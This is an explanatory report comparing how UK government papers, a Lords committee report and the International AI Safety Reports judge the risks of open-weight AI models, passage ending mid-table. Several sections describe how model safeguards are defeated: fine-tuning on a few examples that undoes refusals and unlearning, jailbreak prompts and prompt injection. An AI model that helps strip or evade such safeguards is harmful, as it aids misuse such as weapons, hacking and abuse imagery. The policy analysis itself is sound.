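# Open-weight model risks in UK and international government assessments of frontier AI

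## Open model release and the assessments compared

An open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1 or one of Meta's Llama models, is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model stays on computers that its developer controls, and outsiders use it through a website or a programming interface. Governments care about the difference because a developer that publishes its weights gives up most of its control over how people use them.

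Between 2023 and 2026, British and international bodies published several assessments of frontier AI, the UK government's term for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. Three appeared in October 2023, shortly before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park: the UK government's discussion paper *Frontier AI* (2023) and two annexes, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* and *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) in February 2024. The Bletchley summit also led to an international series of reports under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The series consists of an interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* in May 2024, the first full *International AI Safety Report*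 (2025), and the current edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues. The assessments address much the same dangers but draw on different evidence, and they do not all measure danger in the same way.

### From closed to open

Weights are numbers, and a large model has billions of them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for a Brussels think tank, describes them as the parameters that set how a model prioritises the different parts of its input. In pre-training, the first stage of training, a developer has the model predict the next word across an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights after each mistake. In *Frontier AI*, the UK government put the cost of developing the most capable models of 2023 in the tens of millions of pounds, with the vast majority of the computing power going into pre-training. Fine-tuning,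 which trains an existing model further on a smaller and more specialised set of data, costs a tiny fraction of that. Anyone who downloads the weights therefore gets the result of the expensive pre-training free and can often afford to continue the training.

People often call open-weight models "open source", which overstates how much the developer has shared. Most developers withhold the training data and training code, which people would need to rebuild the model or check what went into it. The Lords committee found the term "open source" contested and used "open access" instead, meaning models towards the open end of a spectrum. This term is looser than "open-weight", because a developer can publish a lot about a model's code and design and still withhold the weights.

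The committee based its account of the release spectrum on the work of Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which runs the main repository of open models. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the publicised releases of 2018 to 2022 into six levels. At the most closed level, where the paper places Google's PaLM, nobody outside the developer can use the system. In a staged release, the developer releases a system in steps and studies misuse in between, as OpenAI did when it published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months of 2019. Hosted access gives users a simple interface to a model on the developer's servers. Cloud or API access, which OpenAI chose for GPT-3, lets outside programmers send queries from their own software and sometimes fine-tune the model remotely. A downloadable release, such as Meta's OPT, lets users download the weights. A fully open release, such as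 BLOOM, which was built by a research community of more than a thousand people, adds the training data and documentation.

Further along this scale, control over risk falls and outsiders are better able to audit the system. The sharpest change comes between API access and download, when the developer loses the ability to refuse a request or close an account. "Open-weight" covers every release that allows download, whether or not the data are released too.

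A system's place on the scale can change. Anyone can now download GPT-2 in full, and the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after Stability AI had begun cautiously with a hosted version. Developers also move along it by design. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe how the Chinese company Z.AI gave its GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group and through an API, and published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. (Z.AI staff co-wrote the framework, so this is a developer's account of its own conduct.)

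### What changes once the weights are public

A company that finds a fault in a hosted model can correct it for every user at once or switch the model off. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) points out that an open release has no "undo" function. Copies persist, nobody can make users install a corrected version, and those who exploit the fault have the most reason to keep the old one. A developer can always publish a closed model later, and the paper treats this asymmetry as a reason to hold back some highly capable models, at least at first.

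Safeguards are also weaker once a model's weights are released. Some, such as filters that screen requests and answers, run on the developer's servers, and anyone running a downloaded copy can leave them out. Developers also train the model itself to refuse certain requests, but further training can undo this. According to Tse and colleagues, a small number of harmful examples is enough, and techniques meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge have failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also erode refusals without the user intending or noticing it. The strongest defence so far is to remove hazardous material from the training data, though the model can still use such material if a person supplies the text.

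Only one capable team has to do this work, because it can republish the stripped model for everyone else to download. Hardware remains an obstacle for the largest models, since a stripped copy needs the same machines as the original unless somebody shrinks it first. Tse and colleagues therefore think the risk at the frontier lies mainly with well-resourced actors.

Finally, the developer can no longer see how people use the model. An API operator sees the requests, can limit their rate, and can sometimes trace abuse to an account, but a person running a model at home leaves no such record. The operator can also mark generated images or text as artificial, while a private user can remove the marking or never apply it.

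Safeguards on closed models can also fail. Users get around refusals with cleverly worded prompts, and customers have used remote fine-tuning services to override safeguards on hosted models. A comparison that assumes closed developers have perfect control will exaggerate the risk that openness adds. Closed developers still have the chance to notice a failure and respond to it, but this helps only to the extent that they look for failures.

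### The case for publishing

Open weights let outsiders check a developer's claims against the model itself. Some research on how models work internally, and some on how to make them safer, needs direct access to the parameters, which an ordinary API does not give. Organisations can run an open model on their own premises when their data must stay on site, or adapt it to a language that large companies neglect. Cyber defenders can use open models on their own systems without depending on a few suppliers. Small firms that start from free weights avoid the cost of pre-training, which makes it cheaper to enter the market. Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai told the Lords committee that open models create a "virtuous circle" as more people experiment. The committee wanted both open and closed developers in the UK market.

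Researchers dispute how far these benefits depend on publishing the weights. In ordinary software, openness has tended to help defenders, because volunteers find and repair faults. Seger and colleagues doubt that the same holds for AI models, because their faults take longer to study and the repairs are seldom simple and reach downstream users unevenly. They propose "structured access", in which researchers and auditors get deeper access than the public but the weights are not released. Solaiman had already identified the drawback that the developer keeps its power by deciding who gets access, which leaves auditors in a weaker position than if they needed no permission. There are also no good figures for the economic gain. Özcan and colleagues found few studies specific to advanced open-weight models and had to argue by analogy from open-source software and open science.

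### The four harms and the documents

The comparison covers four harms, all of which Annex B named in 2023. With biological weapons, a model might gather or explain knowledge that a would-be attacker lacks. In cyber-attacks, it might write tailored phishing messages or help with malicious code. Disinformation means false or manipulative content made in bulk, including convincing fake images and voices. Synthetic child sexual abuse material is AI-generated or AI-altered imagery of child sexual abuse.

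Openness affects these risks in different ways. The loss of safeguards matters most where a model has dangerous knowledge or skills, as with pathogens and hacking. For abuse imagery, private use matters at least as much, because someone running an image generator at home doesn't need a company's permission. The missing labels help people spread disinformation.

The table sets out the documents.

| Assessment | Date | Author | Purpose | Kind of evidence | Time horizon | Official status |
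|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier AI* | 25 October 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Inform discussion at the Bletchley summit | Published research, with comments from outside reviewers | Current models and the next several years | Discussion paper, not government policy |
| Annex A | October 2023 | Government Office for Science | Describe possible futures for AI | Expert consultation and scenarios | 2030 | Annex to the discussion paper |
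| Annex B | October 2023 | UK government | Assess safety and security risks of generative AI | Intelligence assessments, research, expert views, open sources | 2025 | Government assessment, published as an annex |
| Lords committee | 2 February 2024 | Communications and Digital Committee | Advise on the likely course of language models and the action needed | 41 expert witnesses, over 900 pages of written evidence, visits | Three years | Committee report to Parliament, with recommendations to government |
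| Interim international report | May 2024 | Expert team chaired by Bengio | Inform the AI Seoul Summit | Synthesis of research | Present evidence and coming years | Interim scientific report |
| International report, 2025 | 29 January 2025 | Expert team chaired by Bengio | Build a shared scientific understanding of AI risk | Synthesis of research | Present evidence and coming years | Independent; commissioned by the UK; no policy recommendations |
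| Bengio and colleagues | February 2026 | Expert team chaired by Bengio | Update that understanding for policymakers | Synthesis of research, with forecasts and scenarios | Present evidence, with capabilities to 2030 | Independent; UK-supported secretariat; no policy recommendations |

The documents also differ in scope. *Frontier AI* covers general-purpose models and leaves out powerful narrow systems such as the image generator DALL·E 3 and the protein-structure program AlphaFold. The Lords committee chose language models as a contained case study, and the 2026 international report covers a narrower set of risks than its predecessor. A harm may get little space in a document because it fell outside that document's remit.

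Some of the same people also contributed to several of these assessments. Bengio sat on the panel that reviewed *Frontier AI* before he took charge of the international series, and two of his fellow reviewers, Arvind Narayanan and John McDermid, are senior advisers to the 2026 edition. Solaiman reviewed the same paper and gave evidence to the Lords committee, which cited the government's papers in its footnotes. Agreement among these documents is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among bodies that had worked separately.

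### Likelihood, severity and marginal risk

Uplift is how much a model increases a person's ability to cause harm, compared with the tools they already had. A chatbot that only repeats what any search engine returns gives no uplift, even if its answer looks alarming. Marginal risk applies the same kind of comparison to release decisions. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 defined it as the extent to which publishing an open-weight model would raise or lower a given risk, relative to alternatives such as closed models or other technologies. Publishing a model can lower a risk because defenders get the model too. The result also depends on which alternative is used for comparison. A model may give uplift over a search engine but add little risk if a poorly guarded closed model already offers the same help.

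An assessor can therefore rank harms by how likely they are, how bad they would be, or how much openness adds to them, and the three rankings may differ. Suppose, using invented figures, that harm A happens all the time and causes 10,000 units of harm a year. Harm B has a 0.1% chance of happening in any year and would cause 1,000,000 units if it did, an expected 1,000 units a year. Harm A ranks first by likelihood, and harm B ranks first by severity.

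Suppose that open release adds 20% to the expected harm of each. It then adds 2,000 expected units a year to A and 200 to B, so A's marginal risk is ten times B's. If B's yearly chance were 1%, its expected harm would be 10,000 units and open release would add 2,000, the same as for A. If the chance were above 1%, B's marginal risk would be higher than A's.

The equal 20% is also a guess. If people can already commit Harm A easily with existing tools, openness might add only 1% to it, or 100 units, and would then add more expected harm through B, even at the original 0.1%. In expected value, a single loss of a million units is also no worse than a century of Harm A, but a government responsible for hospitals and public order might reasonably disagree.

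The order of the two harms depends on a probability that nobody has measured. The share that openness adds is hardly better known. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the extra risk of open-weight models over closed ones among the field's uncertainties, and Tse and colleagues note that most evaluations still make no systematic comparison with existing tools. Official wording is too coarse to settle the order. Annex B used a scale that ties phrases to percentages, and its lowest band, "remote chance", runs from 0 to 5%. That band includes 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and at 5% openness would add 10,000 units to Harm B, five times what it adds to Harm A.

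## Intelligence-based judgement: the UK security assessment to 2025

In October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said at the Royal Society that the government had taken the "highly unusual step" of publishing its analysis of AI risk, including an assessment by the UK's intelligence communities. His *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) introduced all three government papers together. The accompanying press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* (2023), cited intelligence assessments as a source specifically for Annex B.

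Annex B is six pages long, including the cover, and has no footnotes. The government limited it to the key risks and to the period up to 2025, citing the rapid progress of AI, the lack of agreement on how to measure or compare models, and the wide range of things the technology could do. The risk overview refers to "the next 18 months", which from October 2023 runs to about April 2025, so "to 2025" includes only the first few months of that year.

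### The probability yardstick

The scale of phrases and percentages in Annex B is the probability yardstick used by British intelligence analysts. It has seven ranges, and "likely" means 55 to 75% whoever uses it. Defence Intelligence, part of the armed forces' Strategic Command, developed the first version in the early 2000s (Defence Intelligence, 2023). The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), a post within the Joint Intelligence Organisation, now leads a profession of more than 1,700 analysts who use the scale.

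The ranges have gaps between them, such as 20 to 25%, because Defence Intelligence believes a continuous scale would give a false impression of accuracy. Analysts prefer words to numbers for a similar reason. According to the UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), most intelligence judgements do not come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look more exact than it is. The percentages therefore express how strongly analysts believe something. Dhami (2018), in *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, calls them subjective probabilities and notes that the information behind them may be incomplete, biased or deliberately misleading.

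The table translates the judgements in Annex B that bear most on open models and on the four harms.

| Judgement for the period to 2025 | Phrase used | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI keeps lowering barriers for less sophisticated attackers | Almost certainly | 95–100% |
| Open-source models improve | Almost certainly | 95–100% |
| Dependence on physical supply chains still impedes sophisticated physical attacks by terrorists | Almost certainly | 95–100% |
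| Risks emerge that nobody anticipated | Almost certainly | 95–100% |
| Criminal use makes scams, ransomware, child sexual abuse images and other crimes more frequent and sophisticated | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Physical risks rise as generative AI enters infrastructure | Likely | 55–75% |
| Generative AI speeds up some related technologies, a group that includes biotechnology | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
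| Generative AI fully automates computer hacking | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Open-source models overtake the leading commercial frontier models | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |

Some of these figures are higher than the words suggest. "Unlikely" means at least a one-in-four chance, and a one-in-four chance of fully automated hacking within 18 months would give a government good reason to prepare. In May 2025 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-security agency, still thought fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely" before 2027. But in June 2026 British, American and allied agencies warned in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) that frontier models would transform hacking within months.

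Several of the most important statements in Annex B have no yardstick phrase and so no percentage. The government called digital risks the "most likely" and thought criminals "less likely" to create new kinds of malware, but gave no probability for either. The entry on weapons uses "can" and "could" throughout. Under PHIA's *Common Analytical Standards* (2025), a judgement should be testable, with a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe. These web pages were published after Annex B, but PHIA (2019) had already included the standards as an appendix to its guide for analysts. By these standards, the weapons entry is hardly a forecast, because almost nothing that happened before 2025 could have shown it to be wrong.

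### Digital risks first, weapon instruction last

The UK government sorted the risks into three overlapping groups. It judged digital risks, such as cyber-attacks, fraud, scams, impersonation and child sexual abuse images, to be the most likely and to have the highest impact up to 2025. It expected risks to political systems and societies, such as mass deception, to become as significant as the digital ones. It said physical risks would "likely rise" as organisations built generative AI into infrastructure and buildings.

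The government probably used "impact" to mean the total harm it expected within the period, which gives more weight to crimes that happen every day. A ranking by worst conceivable outcome would not have put digital risks on top, because a successful biological attack could kill far more people than a wave of fraud.

Biological weapons do not fit easily into any of the three groups. The physical group covers AI systems that fail or come under attack inside infrastructure, not terrorists asking a chatbot about pathogens. The UK Government's *Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025* lists that problem separately, as "weapon instruction", among six "most significant risks". It comes last, after cyber-attacks, digital vulnerabilities, distrust of information, political influence and insecure use. (This is the order in the original PDF. The current web page repeats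 the cyber-attack entry at the end, evidently by mistake.) The government did not call the list a ranking, but its order roughly follows that of the groups, so last place is at least a hint of lower priority.

In its short entry on weapons, the government said that generative AI can assemble knowledge about physical attacks by violent non-state groups, including attacks with chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Leading AI firms were building safeguards, but their effectiveness varied. An attacker would still have to acquire components and manufacturing equipment, and would need tacit knowledge, the practical skill learned by doing and seldom written down. The government added that these barriers had been falling and that generative AI could accelerate this.

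In a separate paragraph on terrorism, the government was almost certain that dependence on physical supply chains would "remain an impediment" to sophisticated physical attacks. This means a probability of 95% or more that the obstacle would remain. A determined group could still overcome it, so the judgement does not give the probability that an attack would fail. Annex B contains no estimate of how likely a biological attack was, with or without AI.

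Disinformation gets much fuller treatment, with two of the six entries covering fake news, realistic bots, personalised messages and AI tools' demonstrated ability to persuade people on political questions. The government also noted that watermarks and similar authentication methods were unreliable. On cyber-attacks, it distinguished uses that worked in 2023, such as tailored phishing and copying existing malware, from less mature ones, such as finding new vulnerabilities. The summary puts synthetic child sexual abuse material in the top group, but none of the six entries is about it, and it appears only twice in the paper, each time in a list of crimes. Annex B is therefore good evidence that the government considered this harm pressing in 2023, but it contains almost no analysis of how the harm would grow.

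Sunak reversed the emphasis when he presented the papers. He began with chemical and biological weapons, then discussed terrorism, and then mentioned cyber-attacks, disinformation, fraud and child sexual abuse in a sentence about criminals. He did not contradict the ranking, because he was speaking about all three papers and gave no dates or probabilities. But anyone who heard only the speech would have misjudged which dangers the intelligence-based paper ranked highest.

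### Open models in paragraph 4

The government discussed open models in one paragraph of Annex B, the fourth of ten, in a section about the AI industry. It called them "open-source" without defining the term, and observed that they were spreading generative AI quickly by reducing "the barriers to entry for developing models". These barriers, such as the cost of pre-training, affect people who build models. The next paragraph is about the barriers to committing attacks for less sophisticated attackers, and covers generative AI in general, including closed models.

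The assessment forecast that open models, which had mostly lagged behind the frontier, would almost certainly improve but were "highly unlikely" to be more capable than the leading commercial models by 2025. In Annex A, the Government Office for Science also expected open models to improve but stay behind the frontier. On the yardstick, "highly unlikely" means a 10 to 20% chance that open models would take the lead. The government could have used "remote chance" if it had wanted to rule this out more firmly.

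A forecast about which models lead is of limited use for judging danger. It would still have been correct if open models had matched closed ones, and open models could also do harm while well behind. If they trailed the frontier by a year, any dangerous skill that a closed model had in October 2023 would be available in an open model by October 2024, inside the period that Annex B covers, and users could remove whatever safeguards the developer had trained into it. Safety depends on whether a model is good enough to help with a particular attack, and the government set no threshold for that.

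The paragraph ends with a security concern. The government wrote that wider access has global implications, especially where a model could "allow malicious use through lack of effective safeguards", but it named no particular harm. None of the six entries on significant risks, including the one on weapons, mentions open models. A reader could infer a link, since a model with no safeguards would remove one obstacle for a would-be weapon maker, as it would for someone writing phishing emails or making abuse images. But the government did not make that inference, so Annex B should not be cited as an official finding that open models raise the risk of biological weapons.

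The government did not estimate marginal risk either. It noted that safeguards at leading firms also varied in effectiveness, but did not assess how much worse an open model would be than a poorly protected closed one. Nor did it mention benefits to security in the paragraph. Elsewhere in the paper, it worried that organisations might come to rely on AI supply chains "controlled by a small number of firms", a problem that open models might ease.

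Later intelligence work went a little further on cyber intrusion, one of the four harms, by putting a probability on an effect of openness. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, the NCSC judged that the release of capable open-source models "likely" (a probability of 55 to 75%) makes it easier for both defenders and attackers to build similar models and specialised tools. The assessment does not cover biology, disinformation or abuse imagery.

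### How far the judgements can be checked

Readers outside government cannot inspect the evidence behind Annex B. The government named the kinds of source it used but did not link any of them to a particular judgement. The paper's figures show how quickly apps gained users, who builds notable AI systems and how much computation training requires, but none measures an attack or a harm. PHIA asks analysts to keep a fully referenced version of their work for audit, so a better-documented copy may exist inside government.

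Secret sources can still be useful, because intelligence agencies may know what criminals and terrorists are attempting, which researchers can seldom observe directly. If intelligence improved any part of Annex B, it was probably the judgements about how such groups would use AI. It seems less likely to have improved the forecast about open models, since outside researchers can test open models and many commercial ones.

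The published paper also lacks confidence ratings. British analysts can rate their confidence in a judgement as high, moderate or low. UK Government guidance keeps this rating separate from probability because it describes how sound and stable the basis for the judgement is. Annex B gives only probabilities. The government assigned the same probability to open models improving and to supply chains impeding terrorists, but readers cannot tell whether the evidence was equally good for both.

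Assessments based on intelligence can be fuller than Annex B. Three months after it, the NCSC published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, which also draws on classified intelligence. In a table, it rates uplift separately for three classes of attacker at each stage of an attack. Novices gain significantly, from a low base, in phishing and similar deception, but gain nothing in moving through a network they have already entered. The NCSC also stated its assumption that no major AI breakthrough would occur in the period, so readers know what would overturn its judgements. The NCSC paper had only one harm to cover, while Annex B had to cover all of them in six pages.

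The assessment also excludes military uses. An army can download an open-weight model as easily as a criminal can, but the government considered biological weapons only as a threat from non-state groups. The low position of weapon instruction in Annex B therefore does not imply that state weapons programmes would gain little from AI.

The time limit probably affects the ranking most. Short horizons are normal in such assessments. The House of Lords committee noted, for example, that the government's National Risk Register looks only two years ahead for malicious risks. A short horizon suits fraud and phishing, which change quickly when new tools appear. A biological attack may take years of preparation, and the barriers the government listed were falling gradually. The government expected the added risk from AI's convergence with biotechnology and other fields to be felt mostly after 2025,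 which puts much of the biological risk outside the period the assessment covered.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the chance of an AI-assisted biological attack is 0.1% in the first year and doubles each year after. The total chance over five years is about 3%, but only a fifteenth of that falls in the first 18 months. A crime that continues at a steady rate does 30% of its five-year damage in the same period. An assessment that covered only those 18 months would include a much larger share of the crime's damage than of the attack risk, even if the attack were the greater danger over five years. The growth in risk would also not show on the yardstick, because both the 18-month total (0.2%) and the five-year total (3%) fall in its lowest range.

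## Literature review and expert consultation: the other UK papers of 2023

The UK government's other two papers of October 2023 cover a longer period than Annex B, and readers can check far more of their evidence. *Frontier AI*, the main discussion paper for the Bletchley summit, reviews published research and has 279 footnotes. *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, prepared by the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), draws on the office's own literature survey and its consultation of more than 50 experts between April and September 2023. Both papers contain more about open models than Annex B does, including reasons to publish weights.

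### Open release as a tracking problem

In *Frontier AI*, the government discussed open release under "cross-cutting risk factors", meaning technical and social conditions that could make several dangers worse at once, rather than as a danger in its own right. It mentioned open release when explaining how hard it may be to track the use of a model. Without tracking, it is difficult to spot misuse, notice malfunctions or work out who is liable for harm. Other factors include unreliable safety tests, missing standards, weak incentives for developers to pay for safety, and a concentrated market.

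The government compared publishing a whole model with offering access through an API. It gave the familiar warnings that users could cheaply remove a published model's safety features, that private use would probably go undetected, and that no one could take the model back.

But the government also listed several risks of closed models. Customers can copy some of a closed model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Researchers had done this with GPT-3.5 to train Alpaca, which they released openly without GPT-3.5's safety features. Employees or hackers could also steal a closed model's weights and run it as privately as a downloaded one. The government thought developers would have to invest much more in security to keep out the best-resourced attackers. It also noted that a model may take less skill and equipment to use through an API than to download and run, which could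 make misuse easier.

The government wrote that the freedom to copy and adapt a model "is also essential for innovation" and for wider research into AI safety, but it gave no footnote for this strong claim. The evidence for the risks is thin too. For the low cost of fine-tuning, the government cited a *Washington Post* article about technology leaders calling for government action. It added in the footnotes that licences cannot prevent misuse on their own because users often disregard them, and that it was too early to judge a proposed method for making harmful fine-tuning more expensive.

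The government treated openness as a background condition, so it did not have to decide which harms openness would make worse. Losing track of users matters for every kind of misuse, but more for some than for others. The misuse chapter barely mentions open models, though it was the obvious place to work out these differences.

### One sentence on open sourcing

The misuse chapter covers "dual use science" (research that could serve weapons as well as medicine) first, then cyber-attacks, then disinformation, whereas Annex B had put weapon instruction last. The difference probably means little, because the chapter's opening sentence names cyber-attacks first and biological and chemical weapons last. The government also said it had picked out only a few misuse risks and did not mean to play down the others.

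Open sourcing appears only in the science part, in one sentence about biological design tools. These are AI systems, trained on biological data, that help scientists design proteins or other biological agents. The government gave as examples AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and RFdiffusion, which designs new ones. It wrote that safeguards are hard to apply to such tools because they are often open source. The papers on protein models listed in the footnote are evidence of what the tools can do, not of attempts to misuse them.

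General-purpose models are relevant because they can operate other software. A frontier model could run a design tool for someone without the training to use it directly. The government cited ChemCrow, a system that connects a language model to chemistry tools. In this example, the design tool is the open component. The language model could be open or closed, but the developer of a closed model would have a chance to refuse or record the request.

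*Frontier AI* is therefore poor support for a claim that open-weight language models in particular raise the risk of biological weapons. As with Annex B, a reader would have to make the link, in this case by combining the paper's general warning about removable safety features with its passage on biology. *Frontier AI* also does not mention open models in the parts on cyber-attacks and disinformation.

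### Firmer on hacking than on biology

The government reported that experts disagreed about how much advances in AI would add to biological risks. Existing models could give users tailored instructions for laboratory work, had some ability to design and troubleshoot experiments, and could direct robots in a remotely controlled laboratory. Studies had found that they may also explain how to acquire biological and chemical materials. But the government considered the effect of current systems on biological and chemical risks "still limited", and wrote that significant barriers remained for novel laboratory work. It expected advances in AI and laboratory automation to lower some of these barriers in the near future.

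It also noted that studies had not controlled for what a person could find with a web search, so nobody could say whether frontier models added anything to it. Suppose six in ten novices can write a plausible plan with a chatbot's help. The chatbot has given no uplift if six in ten can also do it with a search engine, but a large uplift if only two in ten can, and researchers cannot tell which is true by testing only the chatbot group. Measuring the marginal risk of open release would also require comparing an open model with the closed models already available, and the government cited no such comparison.

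The biology part also draws on fewer sources than it has footnotes. Six of its 16 notes cite the same then-unpublished report by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation. The government relied on that report for its claims about disagreement among experts, models' ability to help in the laboratory, expectations about future models and the remaining barriers. Readers in October 2023 could not check these claims against the report.

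The government made a stronger claim about hacking, writing that frontier AI is "likely to significantly exacerbate existing cyber risks". It noted that criminals were already using AI to impersonate trusted contacts, write persuasive phishing messages and steal login details. Users of underground forums claimed that ChatGPT helped them recreate malware in other programming languages. The government also cited viruses made with AI's help that change over time to avoid detection.

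Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The forum users were describing their own achievements, and the government's source for their claims was Check Point, which sells security products. An example of malware that stays harmless until it finds its intended victim came from a 2018 conference demonstration, before modern chatbots. The government also admitted that current models gave limited uplift because they often made things up or gave unhelpful answers, so it thought their present effect on hacking was small, as it did for biology. The main differences from biology were that criminals had already adopted AI for some kinds of cybercrime, and that the government was more willing to predict that these would get worse.

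The government was less sure whether attackers or defenders would gain more in the end. Defenders can use the same models to scan for weaknesses and detect unusual activity, but the government thought they might fall behind for a while, because fixing weaknesses automatically may need much more capable models than existed in 2023. It also noted that attackers frequently got past models' safeguards using "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into answering. Jailbreaks work on closed models too, so the passage doesn't show that openness was the main problem.

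The section on disinformation starts from the fact that people could already write false content cheaply, which limits how much a propagandist can save by switching to AI. The government expected more harm from the volume of content and from messages tailored to individual readers. It cited the GPT-3 paper, in which people could identify text from the larger models only about 52% of the time, barely better than chance. That experiment did not measure whether the text changed anyone's mind. To support its statement that AI content was already helping disinformation campaigns, the government cited a newspaper article about researchers' alarm over chatbots.

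### Image generators outside the frontier

*Frontier AI* never mentions child sexual abuse. Its cyber section comes closest, listing "sextortion scams" alongside fake kidnappings as a possible source of emotional distress. The footnote there cites an FBI warning about criminals who alter photographs and videos to make explicit content.

The paper's scope explains much of this, because it leaves out image generators such as DALL·E 3. These are the tools most directly suited to making synthetic child sexual abuse material, so a review without them will miss most of the evidence on this harm, however common it is.

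The scope was not entirely consistent, though. The government's diagram of what the Bletchley summit would cover made an exception for narrow AI "with dangerous capabilities", giving AI models for bioengineering as the example. This brought protein-design tools into the discussion even though the text excludes AlphaFold. The government could also have treated an image generator that produces abuse imagery as a narrow system with a dangerous capability, but did not. It did not explain the exception, and may have been thinking only of dangers on the scale of a weapon. It also observed that frontier models were increasingly able to produce images, so the line between general-purpose models and image generators was already blurring.

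The same diagram put "sub-frontier foundation models", meaning general-purpose models behind the leading ones, outside the summit's scope. Most open language models of the time were in this category. The summit's interest in openness was therefore partly about future models, since an open model would come fully into scope only when it reached the frontier. This limit may be reasonable for biological weapons, if only the best models can help, but it makes less sense for phishing or abuse imagery, where an older model may be good enough.

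In the same month, Annex B placed child sexual abuse images in the top group of risks. *Frontier AI* does not assess this harm, so the two papers do not contradict each other.

### Open and closed models in Annex A

GO-Science discussed open and closed models in paragraphs 47 to 53 of Annex A. It began by noting that a few private companies led the market in 2023 and mostly kept their models closed. It said that opening a model to many developers or users raises the risk of malicious use and greatly increases the number of people any regulation would have to cover. But openness also lets a larger community look for biases, risks and faults, and lets users adapt the model to their own needs.

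Closed models may offer fewer opportunities for misuse, but GO-Science warned that when many services depend on a few of them, one weakness can affect all those services. Its example was prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model will read. Undetected bias could spread in the same way. A popular open model can also pass its faults on to everything developers build with it, so the danger comes more from dependence on a few models than from their being closed.

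GO-Science was also concerned about unequal access and about large technology firms buying up start-ups. It added that this risk is "perhaps exacerbated" if the makers of a few closed models have disproportionate influence over how governments regulate them, but gave no example of such influence. *Frontier AI* mentions regulatory capture only in a footnote about market concentration. The Lords committee made regulatory capture one of its main warnings in February 2024.

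The consultation had a similar imbalance. Of the 50 people whom GO-Science thanked by name, seven worked at Google DeepMind, and others came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stability AI, the maker of Stable Diffusion, had one person on the list, and Meta had none. The list included no child-protection charity, although officials from the Home Office and the National Crime Agency contributed. GO-Science could hardly have studied frontier AI without consulting the people who build it, and consulting them does not mean they shaped regulation. It also recognised the problem, judging it "highly likely" (80 to 90% on the probability yardstick) that commercial incentives influence what industry figures say in public and in private.

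Most of the experts did not expect open models to catch up with those of the leading laboratories. The cost of training a leading model was rising, and academics and open-source groups could not raise enough money for the computing power. Even running an existing open model took more computing power than an average academic group had. GO-Science noted as exceptions that Meta had the money to compete and was still releasing larger and more capable open models, and that a new method that achieved similar performance with much less computing power could change the market.

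Something close to the second exception happened within 15 months. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), an update of its work on possible futures, notes that in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a system it had trained at a fraction of its Western competitors' costs. China has since become the leader in open-weight systems. This shows how much the experts' 2023 forecast depended on training remaining expensive, but it does not refute them, since they were asked about catching up with the frontier.

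In paragraph 82 of Annex A, GO-Science argued that future risks would include more acute versions of present ones, so work on today's harms is good preparation for some later ones. It said that concentrating on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term ones "would be inefficient". This seems right where one measure addresses both present and future risks, as when investigators learn how to trace the misuse of a model. The argument is less convincing for biological weapons, where the remaining obstacles include materials and laboratory skill, because a government could become very good at stopping AI-assisted fraud while learning almost nothing about controlling pathogens.

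### Two futures with open models

Annex A also contains five scenarios for 2030, and open models are prominent in two of them.

In "Unpredictable advanced AI", the large laboratories keep building bigger models, but disruption to the chip supply slows them down. Some of their best-known developers, worried about a few companies having too much power, leave to join open-source projects. In the late 2020s, open-source developers combine several AI systems and software tools into agents that can plan and complete complex tasks on their own. They release these agents with few safety measures. In the first weeks, a few people use them in ways that lead to attacks, accidents and some major benefits.

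Cyber-attacks on infrastructure and public services then become much more frequent and severe, and hostile incidents between groups of countries escalate. Intelligence services don't begin to notice terrorist groups trying to develop biological weapons with the new tools until 2030, at the end of the scenario. This is the only mention of bioweapons in Annex A. Meanwhile, academics use the same tools to make a series of rapid scientific discoveries.

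The breakthrough in this scenario comes from people connecting systems that need less computing power and data, not from one company publishing the weights of a giant model. A rule that stopped the largest developers from releasing their weights might not have prevented it.

In "AI 'Wild West'", AI is less advanced, but large companies compete with start-ups, open-source developers and authoritarian states to supply it. Free language models produce large amounts of text that nobody can identify as machine-written, and cloning a voice or face is easy. Criminal groups use these tools for scams and fraud, and other groups, including some working for states, use them for espionage, misinformation and political interference. Businesses lose trade secrets on a large scale. The scenario does not include terrorists with biological weapons. The mainstream companies have fairly effective safety systems,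 but the authorities cannot keep up with the volume and variety of misuse.

Neither scenario includes sexual abuse imagery, although convincing video and easy face cloning would make it easier to produce. GO-Science did not mention child sexual abuse in Annex A, but explained that each narrative describes only the most notable issues and that other misuse would still occur.

GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), a longer version that the government published in April 2025, gives each scenario scores from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The table lists the scenarios with the widest access first.

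| Scenario | Access | Safety | Capability | Global cooperation | Use |
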